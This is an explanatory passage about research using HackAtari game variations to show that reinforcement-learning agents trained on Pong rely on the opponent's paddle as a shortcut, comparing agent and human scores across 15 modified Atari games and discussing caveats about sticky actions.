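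Maps of the parts of the screen that influence an agent do not reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Researchers have to change the game to expose it. Delfosse and colleagues created a version of Pong in which the opponent stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. A person who follows the ball should find this version no harder than the original, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle can no longer use it as a guide.

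The version belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of Atari games made by altering values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, it can stop all the cars, and in Space Invaders it can move the shields by a few pixels. For 15 games, including Pong, the researchers chose variations that lowered most agents' scores but that they expected people to handle at least as well as the original. They then tested more than 120 people. Human scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA, which adapted best among the standard methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

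Delfosse and colleagues say that all of these agents trained with sticky actions at a stickiness of 0.25, and they used the same setting in their tests. The evidence is best for the PPO agents, which they trained themselves. They downloaded most of the others, so for those agents the claim depends on how other researchers ran the training. The original Pong finding comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and the 2025 study does not specify whether the agents in that earlier paper had trained with sticky actions.

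An agent may score lower in a changed game only because its network has never seen a similar picture, so a lower score does not prove that the agent used a particular shortcut. This explanation is less convincing in Pong, where the ball and both paddles look the same as before, although a motionless opponent is still unfamiliar.

Sticky actions would have given the agents little reason to abandon the shortcut. They delay the agent's own paddle, but the opponent still follows the ball, so the opponent's position remains just as informative. An agent that relies on that position needs no more precision than one that watches the ball.
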